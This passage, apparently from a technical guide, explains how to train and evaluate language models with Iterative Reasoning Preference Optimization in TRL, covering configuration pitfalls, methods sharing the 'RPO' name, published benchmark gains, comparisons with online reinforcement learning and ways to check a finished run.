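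In any version of TRL, you can check whether the reference model is current by looking at the metrics before the first update. The model and its reference should be identical at that point, so the logged `rewards/margins` should be zero and the DPO part of the loss should be 0.693. A clearly positive margin at the start of the second round suggests that the reference is too old. TRL normally logs every ten steps, so setting `logging_steps=1` helps here.

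By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence, including both prompt and response. IRPO's solutions give their answer on the last line, so truncation removes the answer first. If the prompt takes 800 tokens, as it might with several worked examples, only 224 remain for the solution. Longer solutions are cut off, so the NLL term trains the model on unfinished solutions, and the DPO term compares solutions without the answers that determined which one was preferred.

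Raising the limit may not be enough for models that write very long chains of thought. In the outline above, `make_pairs` should discard anything too long, as in the paper. Setting `max_length=None` turns off truncation entirely.

TRL adds a model's chat formatting automatically when the pairs are stored as conversations, but not when they are stored as plain text. If the model wrote its solutions in a chat format and the pairs contain only the bare problem, training adjusts the probability of those solutions given a different prompt from the one used to generate them.

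TRL logs the winners' log-probability as `logps/chosen`. The NLL term should keep this value from falling. If it falls steadily, "sft" may be missing from the list of losses, its weight may be in the wrong position, or α may be too small for the length of the solutions.

The curve can be noisy because some batches contain harder problems or longer solutions. `rewards/chosen` is easier to read because it measures change since the start of the round. It is β times the change in the winner's log-probability, so it starts at zero and becomes negative if the winner becomes less likely. For example, if the winner's log-probability falls from −60 to −80 and β is 0.1, `rewards/chosen` is −2. `rewards/accuracies` is the share of pairs in which the winner's log-probability has risen more, or fallen less, than the loser's. It can therefore be close to 100% even when both responses are becoming less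 likely. None of these curves replaces a test on held-out problems.

IRPO averages the NLL over the tokens of each winner, so short and long winners count equally. TRL's "sft" loss may average differently. Hugging Face defines it as the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response but doesn't specify the averaging. Many programs pool all the tokens in a batch, which gives longer winners more weight. With one 100-token winner and one 400-token winner, the longer one would get 80% of the weight instead of half.

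A test with two pairs can show which averaging method an installed version uses. If the shorter winner has 100 tokens with an NLL of 0.5 per token, and the longer one has 400 tokens with an NLL of 1.0 per token, then with "sft" as the only loss, averaging within each winner first gives 0.75, while pooling the tokens gives 0.90. A program that doesn't divide by length would give 225, the mean of 50 and 400, and an α of 1 would then weight the NLL term far too heavily.

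### Methods that share the name

TRL's documentation has used "RPO" for both IRPO and Regularized Preference Optimization, which Liu and colleagues derived from theory. At least two other preference-training methods are also called RPO.

| Full name | Introduced by | Data | Loss | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization | Pang and colleagues, 2024 | Right and wrong solutions, newly sampled each round | DPO + NLL of the winner | Better reasoning |
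| Regularized Preference Optimization | Liu and colleagues, 2024 | A fixed set of preference pairs | DPO + SFT | Preventing over-optimization |
| Relative Preference Optimization | Yin and colleagues, 2024 | Preferred and rejected responses to related prompts | DPO-style comparisons across prompts | Learning from more comparisons |
| Reward-aware Preference Optimization | NVIDIA, 2024 | Pairs with a numerical score for each response | Matches the margin to the difference in scores | Using how much better the winner is |

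Regularized Preference Optimization is the easiest to confuse with IRPO because both use the same loss terms and the same `loss_type` in TRL. In the code, they differ in their settings. Hugging Face gives the regularized method an SFT weight of 0.005 and a β of 0.01, compared with 1.0 and 0.1 for IRPO. If TRL averages over tokens, the SFT term on a 100-token winner would outweigh the DPO term only once the margin passed about 5.3. The winner's log-probability would have to rise by 530 relative to the loser's to reach that margin, compared with 22 for IRPO to reach its own crossover. If the weight applied to the NLL of the whole response, the two terms would pull equally at the start of training. Copying the 0.005 into another program without checking how it averages could produce a very different balance.

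The regularized method addresses over-optimization, in which a model exploits errors in what it has learned about people's preferences. IRPO checks answers against known solutions, so it mainly addresses a different problem. The main difference between the two methods is IRPO's loop, since a single round of training on an existing set of pairs uses IRPO's loss without its repeated sampling.

Relative Preference Optimization also compares preferred and rejected responses from different prompts, and gives more weight to comparisons between similar prompts. A batch of four pairs could supply sixteen comparisons instead of four. This would not suit IRPO's problems well, because comparing a correct solution to one problem with an incorrect solution to another is not very informative unless the problems are closely related.

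Reward-aware Preference Optimization uses the size of the score difference between two responses, which DPO ignores. Suppose one pair has scores of 9 and 8.5 and another has scores of 9 and 2. DPO treats the first response as the winner in both pairs and keeps pushing the margin wider. The reward-aware method targets a small margin for the first pair and a large one for the second. IRPO's pairs all have the same score difference, so its size adds no information.

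RPO also stands for Reward Partitioning Optimization, which trains on single responses with scores instead of pairs. It normalizes the scores to avoid training a separate model to estimate how good a response should be.

When a text uses only the name "RPO", readers can usually identify the method from its data and loss. Numerical scores for both responses point to the reward-aware method, and comparisons between prompts point to the relative one. If the loss is DPO plus SFT, repeated sampling and checked answers indicate IRPO, while a fixed set of general preferences suggests the regularized method. The setting `rpo_alpha` shows only that the method is one of these last two, and readers need the software version to interpret its value.

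## What gains to expect, and where the method falls short

In the original experiments, IRPO raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy by 26 points on GSM8K, 9 on ARC-Challenge and 8 on MATH. Most of each gain came in the first round. Later studies found that repeated rounds of DPO can perform nearly as well as online reinforcement learning, but most tested related methods rather than IRPO itself.

### The 2024 results

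The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, that Pang and colleagues reported. Majority voting means sampling 32 solutions and taking the most common final answer. The other rows use one solution per question.

| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
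| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |
| Starting model with majority voting | 70.7 | 82.9 | 18.8 |
| Final model with majority voting | 88.7 | 87.9 | 29.1 |

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) started from a model that already scored 94.0% on GSM8K, which leaves little room for improvement on that test.

SFT on GSM8K's human-written solutions reached 63.5%. SFT on the winners, which amounts to one round of STaR, did slightly better. Pang and colleagues did not run further rounds, so their results don't show how much repeated SFT would have narrowed the gap with IRPO.

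Voting over 32 solutions gave the starting model much of the improvement that the first round of training did, and slightly more on MATH. Training makes that improvement available in a single solution, which takes far less compute to produce than 32. It also added gains beyond those from voting, since the final model beat the starting model by 18 points on GSM8K, 5 on ARC and 10 on MATH when both used voting.

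### New rounds or more pairs?

A second round adds more training data, and a better model generates it. To separate these two effects, Pang and colleagues ran a single GSM8K round with twice as many pairs per problem. This raised accuracy only a little, from 73.1% in the normal first round to 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. Doubling the data for STaR also helped only a little, raising accuracy from 65.2% to 66.9%.

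The comparison is not perfectly matched. At 16 pairs per step, the usual limit of 5,000 steps covers 80,000 pairs, but the doubled set had roughly 115,000. Unless the limit was higher for this run, some pairs went unused, while two normal rounds could run for 10,000 steps in total.

Later work with DPO also suggests that extra pairs from the same model add little. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on every combination of right and wrong solutions to a problem instead of one random pair, and saw no substantial change. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, varied the number of solutions sampled per problem in iterative DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. Going from 2 to 16 solutions tripled the number of pairs and took five times as long, but average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell from 21.7% to 20.7%, compared with 17.9% for the untrained model.

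Rao and colleagues blame lucky answers. Human experts judged 28% of accepted solutions to be false positives when the model needed two attempts to get one accepted, and 49% when it needed five to eight. This is a reason to doubt that IRPO needs 30 solutions for hard problems. For easy problems, a large sample helps find mistakes. A model that is right 95% of the time produces both a right and a wrong solution in about 10% of samples of two, but in 79% of samples of 30.

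### How small a gain is real?

The gain on GSM8K shrank with each iteration, from 17.5 points to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5. The last gain is too small to distinguish from chance, because the final model's score has a standard error of 1.1 points on GSM8K's 1,319 questions. The standard error is √(p(1−p)/n) for a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, which gives 1.0 points on ARC's 1,172 questions and 0.6 on MATH's 5,000.

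Two models that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely by counting the questions that only one of them gets right. If there are d such questions, chance alone typically makes the models' numbers of correct answers differ by about √d. The last GSM8K round gained about 7 questions and the last ARC round about 6. For those gains to be twice the typical chance difference, the old and new models could differ on only about 12 GSM8K questions and 9 ARC questions, less than 1% of either test. So few differences are very unlikely after thousands of training steps.

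The third GSM8K round got about 41 more questions right, a gain that would stand out from chance unless the two models differed on a third of the questions. The last MATH round got about 45 more right, but that gain would stand out from chance only if the models differed on fewer than about 500 of the 5,000 questions, which they may or may not have done.

Results also vary between training runs. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) repeated DPO runs with different random seeds and found a standard deviation on GSM8K of 0.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.0 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. Pang and colleagues report one score per model, so the uncertainty in their results is larger than the test size alone implies.

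The experiments also covered only one starting model and three tasks with answers that a program can check. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear how the method would do on general instructions with no clear best answer. Each round discarded the earlier pairs but reused the same problems, and that reuse is probably one reason the gains shrank. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) instead split a large collection of problems across rounds of iterative DPO, using about 160,000 per round. With a smaller collection, it reused all the problems and stopped when accuracy no longer improved significantly.

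### Replacing the known answers

In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested IRPO on a second model, the base version of Llama 3 8B. They compared it with their own method, ScPO, which works without known answers. Four of them also worked on IRPO, so this is not an independent replication.

In ScPO, the model writes eight solutions to each problem. A solution with the most common answer is the winner, and it is paired with a loser that has the least common answer. The first round uses only problems where at least half of the solutions agree. ScPO uses IRPO's loss but weights each pair by the difference between the two answers' vote shares. If six of the eight solutions agree and the loser's answer appears once, the weight is 5/8. ScPO also trains on new problems written by a model, since it doesn't need anyone to supply the answers.

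| Test accuracy (%) | GSM8K | GSM8K, voting | MATH | MATH, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.2 | 51.8 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| IRPO, round 1 | 61.4 | 72.9 | 18.6 | 26.9 |
| IRPO, round 2 | 64.3 | 72.6 | 20.3 | 26.9 |
| ScPO, round 1 | 61.0 | 71.5 | 17.4 | 25.7 |
| ScPO, round 2 | 63.9 | 71.1 | 19.7 | 24.6 |
| ScPO with known answers where available, round 2 | 66.6 | 74.8 | 20.5 | 26.9 |

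As with Llama 2, most of IRPO's gain came in the first round, which added 20 points on GSM8K, while the second added 3. When each model wrote one solution per problem, ScPO scored within a point of IRPO on both GSM8K and MATH. The combined version beat IRPO by 2.4 points on GSM8K, but it also had 4,500 extra problems in its second round, which may explain the gain. The two scored about the same on MATH.

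Majority answers can stand in for correct answers when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. This is less likely to hold on hard problems. Only about a quarter of the MATH problems produced a clear majority at first. Accepting much smaller majorities increased the training set from 1,800 problems to 6,700, but lowered accuracy after one round from 17.4% to 15.4%. Requiring 70% agreement left only 700 problems and also reduced accuracy, to 14.8%.

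Prasad and colleagues also ran IRPO with scores from a reward model, a separate model trained to rate responses, instead of checking answers against known ones. Accuracy on GSM8K after two rounds was 50.1%, 14 points lower than with the answer check, even though the reward model's training data included GSM8K problems. Replacing the answer check with a general-purpose scorer can therefore remove most of the benefit.

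### Comparisons with online reinforcement learning

The best-known online method for reasoning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of solutions to each problem, then trains the model to make solutions that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. In GRPO, the model usually writes new solutions after every training step, whereas in IRPO it can train for 5,000 steps before writing new ones.

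Lanchantin and colleagues ran DPO without the NLL term and varied how often they updated the model that wrote the solutions. On 1,980 held-out problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of math problems, the starting model scored 33.9%. DPO on solutions from the starting model alone reached 36.4%. Updating every 100 steps gave 39.3%, every 10 steps 39.4%, and every step 39.6%. GRPO scored 38.8%.

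So fresh solutions mattered, but they didn't have to be fresh at every step. The runs with 100-step intervals resemble IRPO with very short rounds. Adding the NLL term to the frequently updated runs did not help, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the winners' log-probability not falling much anyway. They did not test intervals of thousands of steps, so it is unclear how much IRPO would gain from shorter rounds.

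In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran six rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. The trained model averaged 48.2% on a set of math benchmarks, compared with 47 to 49% for similar models trained with online reinforcement learning, and training needed much less computing power. The same approach did little for Llama 3.1 8B. A team with few GPUs could reasonably start with iterative DPO, but the result depends heavily on the starting model.

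A 2026 comparison by Li used DPO without repeated rounds, training Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with the same code and settings for every method. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO, an online method, reached 58.0%, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. At 7 billion, DPO reached 83.9% and SFT only 76.4%, barely above the starting model's 75.8%. Li did not run GRPO at that size, so its 9-point lead over DPO may not hold for larger models. The lead also disappeared on MATH, where five methods applied to the smaller model scored within 0.54 points of each other.

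In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, DPO left GSM8K accuracy at 94.2% and GRPO at 93.7%, about where the model had started, while SFT lowered it to 87.6%. SFT used a learning rate ten times larger than DPO's and far more data, so its drop may partly reflect heavier training. On AIME 2026, a 30-problem competition, GRPO solved six problems, the starting model five and DPO four, but the test is too small to rank them.

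The two approaches can also be used in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with DPO and then online reinforcement learning. Starting reinforcement learning from the DPO model gave consistently better results overall than starting from the SFT model. The DPO winners came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the losers from a much weaker one, so the result supports DPO as a first stage but doesn't test IRPO's way of making pairs.

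### Side effects of repeated rounds

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) studied what else changes when a model trains repeatedly on its own solutions. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using SFT, DPO without an NLL term, and a mixture of the two. Accuracy generally rose, then leveled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

The best method depended on how often the model was already right. On GSM8K, repeated SFT took Llama 2 7B from 41.6% to 53.9%, while DPO reached 48.5%. With Mistral 7B, which started at 61.8%, DPO reached 71.0% and SFT 68.9%. Wu and colleagues suggest using SFT alone when fewer than half of the model's sampled solutions are correct. But the mixture did best for Mistral on MATH, where only 14% were correct. The overall pattern still fits IRPO's first MATH round, where SFT on the winners produced most of the gain.

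Wu and colleagues then looked at test problems that Mistral 7B solved after later rounds of training but not after the first. With up to 64 attempts at each problem, the first-round model solved nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that training mainly helps the model select answers it could already produce. This is weak evidence for the multiple-choice questions, because 64 random guesses among five options would almost certainly include the right one. It is more convincing for GSM8K, where guessing rarely works.

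Online reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy on AMC 2023, a math competition, from 40.4% to 60.4%. With 256 attempts, the trained and untrained models both solved 97.5% of the problems. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compared DPO with SFT on formal reasoning problems, using 4-billion-parameter models. Both models solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while 25 others were solved only by the DPO model and 8 only by the SFT model. The DPO model's more consistent advantage was that it solved problems more reliably over repeated attempts.

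A more reliable model is still useful, since most users ask a question only once. But the solutions became less varied. Wu and colleagues measured the variety of wording, meaning and equations in 50 samples per problem, and all three declined over the rounds for both correct and incorrect solutions. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the model's choice of each next token became much less random in all their runs with updated solutions. Less variety makes further rounds harder, because the model is less likely to find a new approach or make a new mistake.

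Nobody has reported these measures for IRPO itself. But in Prasad and colleagues' second round of IRPO on GSM8K, accuracy with one solution rose by 2.9 points while accuracy with voting fell by 0.4. This suggests that the model was getting closer to its own majority answer, which wasn't improving.

Response length has no consistent trend. Tu and colleagues found it stable over their six rounds. Lanchantin and colleagues saw it collapse in some math runs when they kept the reference model fixed and trained faster, and accuracy fell with it. IRPO updates its reference every round, which should help prevent this collapse. But its NLL term may shorten responses, since averaging over tokens can favor shorter solutions.

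Pang and colleagues don't report testing whether training on one dataset improved results on another. When Wu and colleagues trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on MATH's algebra problems, repeated DPO improved overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. They argue that the model improved on simple problems at the expense of difficult ones. Their measure doesn't establish that, because it divides the gap by accuracy on the easiest level, so it can worsen even when accuracy on the hardest level doesn't fall. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and stayed at 10% on the hardest, the measure would worsen from 0.75 to 0.80.

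Other results on transfer, from two studies that did not use IRPO, are mixed. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), online training on GSM8K improved 58 of 72 results on other math tests. Li found that training on GSM8K had almost no effect, good or bad, on general benchmarks.

### Checking a finished run

The first thing to measure is accuracy after each round on problems not used for training or for choosing a checkpoint. Picking the best of ten checkpoints on a set of problems inflates the score on that set. With 1,000 problems and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.3 points, so it helps to compare the models question by question. If the new model alone solves 60 problems and the old one alone solves 40, the difference of 20 is twice its standard error of √100 = 10, which is about the smallest difference worth believing.

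It helps to score answers with both a strict and a lenient reading of the format, because a large gain under strict scoring could mean only that the model has learned where to put its answer. Before training, Li's 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when its answers had to match the expected format and 62.9% when they didn't have to. Learning the format probably explains little of IRPO's original gain, because Llama 2's starting score of 55.6% was close to the 56.8% that Meta had published for the base model with eight worked examples.

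The next step is to sample perhaps 32 solutions to each held-out problem and calculate the average accuracy, the accuracy with voting, and the share of problems solved at least once. The temperature should be the same for every round, even if later rounds use a higher one for training samples. If the average rises while the share solved at least once falls, the model has become more reliable on some problems but can no longer solve others. If only the accuracy with voting has stopped improving, another round may still help users who sample only one answer.

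The median length of right and wrong solutions is worth tracking separately, along with the share that reach the length limit. A sudden drop in length together with lower accuracy is the collapse that Lanchantin and colleagues saw. A growing share of cut-off solutions means some of the wrong answers are only unfinished.

The number of problems with both right and wrong solutions is a better measure of the training data supply than the number of pairs, which can hide a shortage because IRPO reuses solutions to fill its quota for each problem. The reason problems drop out also matters, because a rise in problems with no right solutions suggests that training has damaged the model or the answer format.

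Finally, it helps to test the model on problems from outside the training set, such as MATH after training on GSM8K, and to record the accuracy at each difficulty level. A test published after the starting model is safer, since the model may have trained on older ones. Prasad and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3 for GSM8K and MATH because the instruction-tuned version might already have been trained on their solutions. The test also needs enough problems, because with 30 problems and 20% accuracy, the standard error is about 7 percentage points.
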